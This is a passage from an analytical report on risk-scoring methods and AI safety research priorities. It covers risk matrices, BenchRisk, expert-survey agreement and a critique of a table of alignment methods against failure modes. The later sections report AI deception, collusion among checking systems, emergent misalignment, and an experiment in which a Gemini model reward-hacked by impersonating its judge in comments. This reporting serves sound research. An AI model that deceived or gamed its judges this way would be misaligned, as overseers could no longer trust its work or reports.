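Krisper makes the same objection to failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that multiplies severity by other ratings, including one for detectability. Better detection can greatly reduce the score without reducing the hazard. A sound way to include detection is to estimate the probability that someone notices the problem and stops it before it does harm. If a fault occurs in 10% of uses and operators catch it in time in 90% of those cases, harm follows in 1% of uses. But detection alone may not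 prevent harm, since a company may notice at once that someone has stolen a dangerous model and still have no way to get it back. Simkin and colleagues first describe the third factor as the ability to control or detect a hazard, but their formula contains only detectability and predictability.

They write that the exact figure for a single risk does not provide much insight, and that the score's value lies in comparing relative levels across models and types of risk. However, a different choice of labels can change those relative levels.

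NVIDIA's preliminary assessment rates a model from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and takes the highest of the three ratings instead of adding or multiplying them. A model with a wide variety of undefined capabilities gets a 5 even if its intended use is entertainment, and an independent committee must approve its detailed risk assessment. Taking the highest rating uses only the order of the levels, so replacing 1 to 5 with any other increasing numbers would give the same result. The method still assumes that a 4 for autonomy is about as serious as a 4 for intended use, and it can't distinguish a model with a single 4 and two lower ratings from a model with three 4s.

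### BenchRisk

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* introduces BenchRisk, a system that scores how well an AI benchmark's makers have guarded against misleading results. BenchRisk's arithmetic has a firmer basis than NVIDIA's. The team listed 57 ways a benchmark could fail and 196 possible safeguards, and applied the list to 26 benchmarks.

In BenchRisk, each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. Each safeguard removes a stated share of the remaining likelihood or severity, so two safeguards that each halve the likelihood leave 0.25. The benchmark earns points equal to the drop in severity times likelihood. For example, developers who can run a test an unlimited number of times can tune a model to it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. The safety benchmark AILuminate restricts how often developers can run it, which the team judged to cut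 the likelihood by 70%, to 0.3. Severity times likelihood therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and AILuminate earns 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in each of five areas, including correctness and longevity, and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100.

Multiplying the likelihoods is justified if they are real estimates of probability and the safeguards work independently. Two safeguards that both depend on keeping the questions secret would fail together after a leak, so multiplying their effects would overstate how much they reduce the risk. The starting value of 1 is a deliberate worst-case assumption, so a common failure and a rare one count equally if they are equally severe. The result therefore measures how much of a list of dangers a benchmark has addressed, which may differ from the chance that a user reaches a wrong conclusion.

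The severity scale is harder to defend. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into four equal bands, from a minor reduction in quality to the complete loss of the benchmark's usefulness. A score of 0.5 would have a clear meaning if it stood for losing half of that usefulness, but the verbal descriptions don't establish this. Removing two "degraded" failures with severities of 0.49 each earns 0.98 points, more than the 0.9 for removing one "catastrophic" failure with a severity of 0.9. Adding severities also ignores overlap between failures, since a benchmark can't lose more than all of its usefulness.

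Adding or averaging scores can hide a very low score in one area. The paper reduces this danger by reporting each benchmark's lowest area score beside its average. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, averages 51 but scores only 4 for longevity. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, averages 43 but scores at least 24 in every area. The averages alone would mislead someone who needs a test that will stay useful for years.

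Rough scores can still work if experience confirms them. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis*, a 2009 blog post, cites evidence that simple weighted sums made better clinical judgements than intuition, even when people chose the weights by intuition. People are good at spotting which factors matter but poor at combining them. The post stresses that people should trust such models only after checking their predictions against what happens.

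The BenchRisk team made a small start on such a comparison by looking at how quickly AI models had improved on seven benchmarks since each was published. Models made comparatively little progress between 2019 and mid-2024 on the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a high longevity score, and improved faster on the others. The team considered the sample far too small to support conclusions, but researchers can repeat the test as more benchmarks age.

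### When adding scores multiplies quantities

Adding scores is legitimate if each step on a scale multiplies the real quantity by a fixed number. The score is then a logarithm, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log(probability × harm) = log(probability) + log(harm)

Suppose each category in the first example stands for a quantity ten times larger than the category before it. Adding the labels 1 to 4 gives 2 + 4 = 6 for risk A and 3 + 3 = 6 for risk B, the same tie that multiplying the labels 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 produced. Multiplying the labels 1 to 4 gives 8 and 9, which wrongly separates the two risks. The lie factor between the third and fourth categories is 27 whether these labels are added or multiplied, even though adding them gives the right answer.

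Engineers add scores in this way under the car-safety standard ISO 26262. According to Krisper, they rate a hazard's severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how well people can control it, all on roughly logarithmic scales, and add the three ranks to find the required safety level. However, the steps are uneven. The second exposure rank covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, the third covers those that occur at least once a month, and the fourth covers almost every drive. Moving from the second rank to the third adds one point for about a fourfold increase in frequency. Moving from the third to the fourth also adds one point, but for someone who drives twice a day the increase is about sixtyfold.

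A well-known example from philanthropy comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that address global problems. It has published scores for the importance, tractability and neglectedness of such problems, using logarithmic scales and adding the three scores. Behind the addition is a product of three quantities:

good per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)

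The three brackets are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. The share solved and the percentage increase each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel and leave good done per extra dollar.

Suppose two points stand for a factor of ten on every scale. A problem that scores 14 for importance, 4 for tractability and 6 for neglectedness totals 24, and one that scores 12, 4 and 10 totals 26. The second problem is a tenth as important, but an extra dollar increases its resources by a percentage a hundred times as large. A dollar therefore does ten times as much good there, which matches the two-point difference between the totals.

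Adding scores works only if a point stands for the same multiple on all three scales and the definitions fit together as they do in the formula. Judges count crowding twice if they lower a problem's scores for both tractability and neglectedness because many people already work on it. The formula also describes small additions to existing work, whereas a grant that multiplies a tiny field's budget by ten may have sharply diminishing returns.

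Rounding also limits the precision of the totals. If judges round each score to the nearest whole point, a total of three scores can be wrong by up to 1.5 points, and the difference between two totals by up to 3. On the scale above, 3 points correspond to a factor of about 32. The second problem's two-point lead could therefore come from rounding alone.

A logarithmic scale also cannot represent zero. A safety method that cannot work has no value, however important its target. But if a scoring grid gives it the lowest mark for tractability, it can still rank above a method that works, with high marks for importance and neglectedness.

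The research survey by O'Brien and colleagues came close to a valid formula. Its tractability question was about progress from a fixed $10 million, which already accounts for how crowded an area is, so importance times tractability could in principle measure the benefit of a grant. But the experts gave only their level of agreement. An expert may strongly agree that an area would reduce the risk of severe harm because they are certain of a small effect or because they expect a large one. The survey could have made the product meaningful by asking for the expected reduction in risk and the share of the problem that $10 million would solve.

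Even well-made logarithmic scores can be added only across the factors of a single project, not across projects. Suppose two projects score 26 points each and help independently. Together they do twice as much good as one of them. On a scale where two points mean a factor of ten, doubling adds only 0.6 points, so the pair scores 26.6 rather than 52. To value the pair, a funder must convert the scores back into quantities before adding them.

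## Do different experts give the same ratings?

The calculations above use each rating as given, but another expert might have placed the same risk in a different cell. If ratings depend heavily on who gives them, two organisations can use the same well-designed matrix and set opposite priorities.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two judges give the same rating. It can be misleadingly high when one rating is much more common than the others, because two judges who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by chance.

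Suppose two reviewers each decide whether 100 proposed safety measures would be effective, and each approves 90 of them.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First reviewer rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 measures. But if both had approved 90 measures at random, they would have agreed on about 82: they would both approve 81 (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and both reject one. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

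kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If each reviewer had approved only 50 measures and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.68. A low kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless. If 90 of the measures really are effective, the list contains too few ineffective ones to show well whether the reviewers can tell the difference.

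Ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "low" and "medium" the same as one between "low" and "very high", while weighted versions count larger gaps more heavily. When many judges use a numerical scale, researchers usually report the spread of their answers instead, as a variance (roughly, the average squared distance from the mean) or its square root, the standard deviation. On a five-point scale, answers picked at random have a variance of 2.

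Merging categories makes raw agreement look better. If one judge rates a risk "high" and another rates it "very high", their ratings will match once the designer combines the two levels, but the matrix will then give a wider range of risks the same rating.

### Three photographs of dangerous edges

Ball and Watt (2013) studied how people use matrices to rate hazards in public leisure activities. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) describes one of Ball and Watt's exercises, in which students used a five-by-five matrix to score three photographs of public places with unprotected edges, where someone could fall to their death. The students had received basic instruction in using a matrix, but no specific training in judging likelihood or severity. Their ratings were neither accurate nor precise.

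Ball and Watt found that different people could rate the same hazard very differently, and that the ratings remained varied after long reflection. They traced the differences to people's worldviews and beliefs. For example, one person may see a cliff path without a fence as an ordinary part of the countryside, while another sees it as negligence.

Trained safety officers might have agreed more than the students did. But if inexperience were the only cause of the disagreement, reflection should have helped more. The hazards were also easier to judge than most AI risks, since everyone can picture a fall from a height and accident records show how often such falls are fatal.

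Organisations add further variation when they design their matrices. Jensen and colleagues cite a study of 99 English hospitals that all used a five-by-five matrix and multiplied the row number by the column number to get a score. The hospitals sorted these scores into coloured risk levels in 28 different ways. Two hospitals could therefore choose the same row and column for a hazard and still rate it differently.

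### What people mean by "likely"

Some disagreement comes from the words that name the rows and columns. Jensen and Hansen (2020), in *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns*, asked 100 students of engineering and workplace safety to place 48 of these words and phrases on scales from 0 to 100. For severity words, the standard deviations ranged from 7 to 22 points. For the likelihood phrase "almost incredible", it was 31, slightly more than if the answers had covered the whole scale evenly.

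These figures probably understate the disagreement, because the team first removed 16 students who had given many implausible answers. Thirteen of the 16 were not native English speakers. The same problem could arise in international panels on AI risk, although experts who work in English would presumably make fewer such mistakes than students.

Ratings of "weekly", "monthly" and "annually" also varied widely. These words have exact meanings, so the students must have differed over how much exposure to a hazard counts as a lot, and defining the words precisely can't settle that.

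The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public to read sentences from the panel's reports and say what probability each one conveyed. People tended to give answers closer to 50% than the panel intended, and their interpretations varied with their ideology and views on climate change. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the probability words, the answers moved closer to the official meanings. Budescu and colleagues (2014) found the same pattern in samples from 24 countries.

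### Do readers understand a finished matrix?

Even if experts agree on every rating, people who use the matrix may draw different conclusions from it. In their first experiment, Sutherland and colleagues showed 1,426 people in the UK two hypothetical flood risks in one of four randomly assigned formats: a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the high-risk corner, or a short paragraph of text. Participants then answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks, such as which of two risks a local programme had reduced more.

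The average scores were 7.6 for the standard matrix, 7.2 for square cells, 7.8 for growing cells and 7.2 for text. Only the matrix with growing cells beat the text by a statistically significant margin, about half a question. Scores within each group had a standard deviation of more than three questions, so they varied far more between readers than between formats.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the axis labels and the position of the explanations. The fivefold labels described earlier raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, by far the largest effect in either experiment. The gain remained large without the questions that asked how many times more likely one risk was than another. The team had worried that these questions caused the gain, because the new labels made the answers easy to read off.

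The new labels also helped readers of plain text. With fivefold labels and a separate key, people who read the text scored 10.9, compared with 10.3 for the standard matrix and 10.1 for the one with growing cells. When the team moved the explanations out of the key, the text became long and dense and its readers' score fell to 9.2, while scores for the two matrices rose to 10.9 and 11.1. Both matrices also did better than text on an overall score that included simpler questions, such as how likely a single risk was.

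Each participant saw only one or two risks at a time, which may have favoured text, because a paragraph describing 24 risks would be much harder to use than one describing two. The experiments still suggest that a designer gains more from putting informative numbers on the axes than from using a grid.

### Expert surveys on AI safety

Surveys of AI experts can show how much raters agree when they know more about AI than students or the public do. Three large surveys used different scales and published different information about the spread of answers.

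| Survey | Panel | What experts rated | Information on spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | 76 of 303 invited (25%) | 27 safety measures against four risks, on five levels of agreement | Charts of how many experts chose each level |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 53 of 515 invited (10%) | 105 research areas, on five levels of agreement for importance and tractability | Variances for 15 areas; only averages and numbers of ratings for another 61 |
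| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts; 20% of traceable invitations led to a completed survey | 24 AI risks, on five-level scales for severity, vulnerability and responsibility | Probability distributions for severity; consensus marks for the other two |

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* surveyed experts in AI safety, infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and biological, nuclear and other weapons. The researchers asked them to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% agreed that sharing incident reports and security information would be effective. For filters that block dangerous requests and answers, the range was 51% to 84%.

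The team published the share of experts at each level, so the charts show the dissent. The list of eight priority measures shows less of it. When 51% agree, the other 49% might be neutral, opposed or unsure, and these have very different implications for a regulator.

The survey also shows how the form of a question can produce apparent agreement. At least 91% of the experts accepted each measure as technically feasible, meaning they did not mark it "not feasible". Yet in written comments, some experts doubted that several measures would work, including "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Only 24 of the 76 experts commented on feasibility, so the survey doesn't show how many of the others shared these doubts.

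The experts also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Some measures ranked higher in these lists than in the individual ratings, and others ranked lower. The team could not tell whether the experts saw a real difference between the two questions or answered inconsistently.

### An average that nobody holds

The main ranking by O'Brien and colleagues gives only the average ratings and the number of experts who gave them. An appendix adds the variances for the five areas with the most agreement and the ten with the most disagreement. One of the disputed areas is "feature and circuit analysis", which tries to work out what individual parts of a neural network do. Seven experts rated its importance, and their ratings had an average of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95.

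An average of 3.43 looks like mild approval, between "neutral" and "agree". But only two sets of seven whole-number ratings fit both figures:

- 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 5, 5
- 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5

No one answered 3 in either set. The experts had split into supporters and sceptics, so the average reflected a lukewarm view that none of them held. If seven experts all think an area is moderately useful, it probably deserves a low place on a funder's list, but if three think it is vital and three think it is useless, the funder should find out why before deciding.

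Four of the ten disputed areas had a combined variance (the average of the variances for importance and tractability) of at least 2, as much as random answers would produce. The most disputed area was building AI systems whose safety people can formally prove, at 2.80. Three of the ten areas concerned the security of hardware and infrastructure, including data centres. The 16 experts who rated methods for detecting hidden capabilities in AI models agreed much more, with a combined variance of 0.29.

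Agreement among a few experts is weak evidence that the whole field agrees. All three experts who rated the importance of the top-ranked area gave it a 5. If only half of all experts would give it a 5, three chosen at random would still all do so about one time in eight.

The choice of experts may also have produced agreement. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written key publications in the listed areas, and asked them to rate areas they knew. These experts were informed, but people who have spent years on a topic are likely to think it important. The survey was anonymous, so the team couldn't check whether experts favoured their own fields.

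### Agreement after three rounds

The closest successor to these surveys is a 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, although its experts rated risks rather than safety measures. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk.

For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the team counted experts as reaching consensus only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median (the middle answer) and more than 60% matched it. Experts rated how vulnerable each of seven groups, such as AI users or infrastructure companies, was to each risk. These ratings reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% of cases where it was "moderately vulnerable".

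Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree on who is highly vulnerable but differ over the middle of the scale. Part of this contrast comes from how medians work. The median can be 5, the top rating, only if about half the experts answer 5, but it can be 3 when answers are scattered over the whole scale. A "moderate" median, like a "medium" cell in a risk matrix, may therefore reflect agreement among the experts or just the midpoint of widely differing answers.

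When rating severity, experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. An average of 21% could mean that everyone gave a figure near 21%, or that a third of the panel said 60% and the rest said 1.5%. The study publishes distributions, so readers can see the spread. Experts also differed when they chose the three risks that concerned them most. Only 26.8% of the panel included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

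*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) used a different method. Its organisers circulated a draft to researchers, governments and AI developers, and revised it several times to set out points of broad consensus. That process can produce a useful shared agenda, but the result is poor evidence of how much experts disagree because the process selects for agreement.

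### Why experts disagree

Vague categories are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. If O'Brien and colleagues had asked for the expected percentage reduction in risk, experts could not have differed merely over what counts as "significantly". Percentages could also reveal disagreement that the vague word hid, because two experts who both ticked "agree" may have had 5% and 50% in mind. A clearer question can therefore be an improvement even if it lowers measured agreement.

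Experts with the same beliefs about a safety measure may also rate it differently because they imagine different events. Suppose two experts rate filters on an AI system's answers as a defence against biological weapons. One pictures an amateur using a public chatbot and answers "strongly agree". The other pictures a government that has stolen the model and can switch the filters off, and answers "disagree". Participants in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* said that more specific scenarios, such as a state using AI to develop a new pathogen, would have made their ratings more precise.

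Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts in their Delphi study may also have pictured different policies when they read the description of "pragmatic" safeguards. They kept the description short because they feared that a figure, such as a share of national income, would influence answers without meaning much to the experts. A detailed scenario removes this kind of disagreement but narrows the question. An estimate for one pathogen and one kind of attacker doesn't show how well a measure works against biological weapons in general, so a survey needs several scenarios to cover the same range of threats.

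Experts who understand the question in the same way still disagree, partly because they know different things. Some have seen confidential test results, while others know more about how past technologies failed. Saeri and colleagues regard disputes about vulnerability as largely factual, so better evidence could in principle settle them. Past losses from cybercrime give some guide to future ones, but experts have no historical frequencies for risks such as AI systems pursuing their own goals, and their estimates of those risks diverged more. Defining terms cannot supply the missing evidence, although sharing what each expert knows may help. Later sections cover procedures for doing that.

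Differences in values cause disagreements that evidence may never resolve. The Delphi study asked experts who was responsible for addressing each risk, and Saeri and colleagues attribute the differences in the answers largely to values. Two experts can agree on everything a cloud computing company did and still disagree about whether it should be held responsible for harm done by its customers' AI systems. Severity scales raise similar questions, such as how bad a permanent authoritarian regime is compared with a million deaths.

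A clear definition can at least show where values affect the ratings. If experts separately rate the probability of an authoritarian takeover and how bad it would be compared with a stated number of deaths, readers can see which question the panel disagrees on, whereas a single severity rating mixes the two answers.

### When experts share a mistake

High agreement among experts is reassuring only if they could have gone wrong independently. Some of each expert's error is shared by the whole panel, perhaps because everyone has read the same influential papers, and the rest is the expert's own. Averaging many ratings removes most of the individual error but none of the shared error.

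Suppose 76 experts rate a safety measure on a five-point scale, and all of them lean one point too high because they rely on the same flawed experiment. On top of this shared error, their individual errors have a standard deviation of half a point. Averaging the ratings reduces the uncertainty from individual errors to about 0.06 points (0.5 ÷ √76). The survey result would look precise and show little disagreement, but it would still be a full point too high. Inviting more experts who trust the same experiment would make the result look even more certain without correcting the shared error.

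Low response rates can create shared errors if people with one outlook are more willing to take part. Industry experts made up 17.2% of those invited to the survey for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, but only 7.9% of those who completed it. The team warns that it may have missed practical knowledge about implementing the measures. If the academics and non-profit staff who made up most of the panel were too optimistic about how audits work inside companies, their ratings would agree closely, and the spread of answers would not reveal the error.

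## Can a table of methods against scenarios be trusted?

A method-scenario table avoids the arithmetic errors of a numbered matrix because nobody multiplies ticks and crosses. But the marks depend on someone's judgement, and many readers will still add up the crosses in each row. Dung and Mai's table, published in 2026 by the IASEAI conference on safe and ethical AI, is a good test case because the paper gives a reason for almost every mark, so readers can compare the two.

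### Seven methods and seven conditions

The rows of the table are methods for making AI systems safe:

- Human feedback: training rewards answers that people rate highly.
- AI feedback: another AI does the rating, following a written set of rules called a constitution.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its imperfect teacher.
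- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains observations and estimates probabilities, but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AIs, training builds the combined skill into those AIs, and the cycle repeats.

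The columns are failure modes, which the paper defines as conditions in which a method has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to bear the method's cost, such as a loss of performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: early in their development, models start pretending to share human goals.
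- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another work together against people.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalisation: a model carries the lessons of its safety training into new situations in dangerous ways.

A tick means the method does not suffer from the failure mode, a cross means it does, and a question mark means the answer is unclear or mixed.

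| Method | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AI feedback | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Weak-to-strong training | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Debate | ? | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Representation engineering | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Scientist AI | ✗ | ? | ✓ | ? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
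| Iterated amplification | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |

Dung and Mai conclude that human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their failure modes, so relying on these three alone carries a high risk. They call Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising "on paper" because these have the fewest failure modes. Private companies will probably not accept the high safety tax of these two methods, but publicly funded projects might. Dung and Mai also want more research on how models generalise from safety training, which is a weakness of every method except Scientist AI. They suggest studying the combination of debate and representation engineering too, since at least one of the two has a tick in every column but one. They describe the analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain" and expect it to be revised as new evidence emerges.

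### Where the marks and the reasons differ

Three marks don't match the reasons given for them. Iterated amplification has ticks for deception and collusion, but Dung and Mai write that the AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both, because these AIs can still reach superhuman ability. Dung and Mai later name debate and Scientist AI as the only methods that may escape the problem of early deception, which also contradicts the tick for deception.

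The third mismatch is that the table gives Scientist AI a question mark under capability, while Dung and Mai conclude in the text that extreme capability is a failure mode for it. They argue that goals might emerge in any sufficiently capable system, and that even a superintelligent chatbot without goals could manipulate people or help someone who misuses it. All three mismatches were already in their 2025 preprint.

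| Method | Crosses in the table | Crosses according to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 5 | 5 |
| AI feedback | 6 | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | 6 | 6 |
| Debate | 5, plus 1 unclear | 5, plus 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | 2 | 2 |
| Scientist AI | 1, plus 2 unclear | 2, plus 1 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | 2 | 4 |

According to the text, representation engineering has half as many failure modes as iterated amplification and no more than Scientist AI. The claim that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest is therefore wrong about iterated amplification, and Scientist AI at best ties with representation engineering.

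The paper's definition of a failure mode supports the higher counts, because a method that "may be prone" to deception has a non-negligible chance of failing and so should get a cross. By the same reasoning, most question marks should also be crosses, since someone who can't tell whether a method would fail can hardly call the chance negligible. Scientist AI would then have three crosses in either version.

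The row for representation engineering is also uncertain. In the discussion, the authors describe the method's safety tax as moderate, although it has a tick in that column. They also say the method is not prone to dangerous generalisation, which they had earlier called a key failure mode.

### Changing one cell at a time

When a few marks are in doubt, readers can change each cell in turn and see which conclusions still hold.

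The conclusion about human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training holds up well. All three have crosses in the same five of the seven columns: capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation and generalisation. Changing any one of those crosses to a tick would still leave four shared columns. Two of the crosses look weaker than the rest. Dung and Mai write that good enough feedback might prevent deception in weak-to-strong training, and that whether AI feedback can prevent emergent misalignment is an open question. If both became ticks, the three methods would have only three failure modes in common, but human feedback would still share four with each of the other two.

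The overlap is slightly smaller than it looks, because the capability column covers two different conditions. Human feedback fails when AI becomes too capable for people to judge its work. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training fail when one generation of AI is too far ahead of the last for the older system to supervise the newer one. Gradual progress to superhuman ability could therefore defeat human feedback without defeating weak-to-strong training. If extreme ability and sudden jumps had separate columns, the three methods would share four of eight failure modes, which is still a lot but too few to call "almost all".

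The conclusion about the fewest failure modes is much more fragile. Even in the published table, iterated amplification and representation engineering tie at two crosses each. Switching any one of their 14 cells between tick and cross would break the tie, with representation engineering ahead in seven cases and iterated amplification ahead in the other seven. The count therefore gives no reason to prefer either method. Scientist AI has only one fewer cross than they do, so if one of its two question marks became a cross, all three methods would tie.

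The case for studying generalisation is stronger. Its column has six crosses, and no other column has more than four. After corrections based on the text, the capability and deception columns have five each, so one further change could create a tie, but generalisation would still be among the most widespread problems. Generalisation would also lead if the table's three similar training methods counted as one row, with four crosses out of five and no more than three in any other column.

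### What a tick hides

Counting crosses gives every condition the same weight. A method's chance of failing because of one condition is

chance of failure = chance that the condition occurs × chance that the method fails if it does

Suppose method A has one cross, for a condition that is 50% likely and would defeat the method 80% of the time. Its chance of failing in this way is 40%. Method B has three crosses, each for a condition that is 5% likely and would defeat it 20% of the time. Its chance of failing in any of these ways is at most 3%. The table has the same range compression as a risk matrix, but with only two levels, a cross or no cross.

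Research on emergent misalignment shows that the same cross could stand for a rare fault that careful developers can avoid or for one that affects every model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-source models. It appeared after a model had nearly finished learning the narrow task it was being trained on, so developers could often prevent it by stopping the training earlier. Larger models were more susceptible, however. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by contrast, all four models became misaligned after further training on each of three narrow datasets, even though differences in their early training had made some much better behaved than others.

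Failures also differ in how easy they are to notice. If developers refuse to pay the safety tax, a method is never used, and everyone can see that. If a model deceives its trainers, the method may seem to work until the model causes serious harm. A government that could pay for any method might ignore the safety tax column. Going by the text, Scientist AI would then have one cross and one question mark, representation engineering two crosses, and iterated amplification three.

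The marks also don't show how strong the evidence is. Dung and Mai call collusion a "clear failure mode" of debate and deception only a "potential" one for weak-to-strong training, but both get a cross. Debate's tick for deception relies on mathematical results showing that honest strategies can win under idealised assumptions, while human feedback gets its tick for the safety tax because companies already use it in their products. Dung and Mai also made all the ratings, so the table doesn't show how far other experts would agree.

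Choosing different columns could also change the ranking. The columns came from a critical reading of the methods and the literature, and were limited to "general" failure modes that could affect many methods. This suits a study of shared weaknesses, but it means that counting crosses makes methods with general problems look worse than methods whose problems are specific to them. For instance, the paper's introduction mentions that representation engineering might fail if dangerous behaviour has no stable pattern inside the model, but the table has no column for this. It also has no column for the possibility that falsehoods are easier to argue for than truths, which would undermine debate.

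Some columns also overlap, so a method with one underlying weakness can collect two crosses. Human feedback gets a cross for capability because people can't judge superhuman work, which is close to the problem in the evaluation column. One of the paper's examples of dangerous generalisation is a model that learns to pretend to be honest during training, which is hard to tell apart from deception.

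Even well-chosen columns describe one condition at a time, but several conditions may occur together. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, warns that judging conditions separately misses these combinations. It cites a study of EU competition law in which researchers chose five features of future AI development. Because these could combine in 486 ways, the researchers assessed each feature mostly on its own.

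Seven conditions that may each be present or absent produce 128 combinations, and some would invalidate a tick given for one condition alone. Debate gets its tick for deception because each system has a reason to expose the other's lies. That reason disappears if the systems are both deceptive and willing to collude. Scientist AI gets its tick for deception on the assumption that it has no goals, but Dung and Mai suspect that goals might emerge at very high capability, in which case the tick would no longer hold.

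### Would evidence from 2026 change any cell?

The clearest candidate is the tick for representation engineering under safety tax. Dung and Mai wrote that there was no evidence of significant losses in performance. Yang, Jiang and colleagues have since tested 23 ways of controlling a model's behaviour on two small Google models (*Does Steering Break Your Model?*, 2026). Most were forms of activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, and the rest included prompting and fine-tuning. No steering method outdid prompting at expressing the desired concept without causing more side effects, such as lower fluency or weaker performance on other tasks. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found that steering models towards emotional or creative behaviour severely reduced their accuracy on a standard knowledge test.

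Better techniques may reduce this loss of performance. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) presents a method that searches for the least disruptive change that achieves a given amount of steering, and reports a better balance between control and capability. Representation engineering also includes techniques other than steering, and a developer might accept some loss of performance for the sake of safety. A question mark therefore fits the evidence better than a tick or a cross. With that change, representation engineering and Scientist AI would each have two crosses and one question mark, based on the text.

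Debate has a question mark for safety tax, partly because nobody had shown that it worked in a highly capable general model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) came closer to showing this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. With ordinary AI feedback, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments impersonating the judge or a critic. In debate training, the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, and the judge remained much harder to fool. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% with AI feedback and 77.3% with training on the correct answers.

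However, debate needed more training steps, and the critic won almost every time by writing at length until the team limited its critiques to 150 words. The experiment therefore adds evidence on the question mark, but not enough to replace it. It also supports the capability cross for AI feedback, which Dung and Mai had based on the lack of evidence that a much weaker AI could supervise a stronger one.

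Dung and Mai suggest making debate cheaper by replacing human judges with AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) found that this might make debate less effective. Reading debates about little-known scientific and technological developments raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the results for AI judges were mixed. For example, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

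The judge in the Google DeepMind experiment was also a weaker AI, so AI judges can be useful, at least during training on problems with clear answers. But the table may need separate rows for debate with human judges and debate with AI judges, because a single row could combine the low cost of one with the safety of the other, even if no real system offers both.

Neither experiment tests whether debate deserves its tick for deception. Kenton and colleagues did instruct some models to mislead the judge, and found that training made the problem-solver ignore the instruction and give correct answers. They consider this a relatively mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently. When they weakened the judge, a critic instructed to mislead kept claiming arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge accepted these claims.

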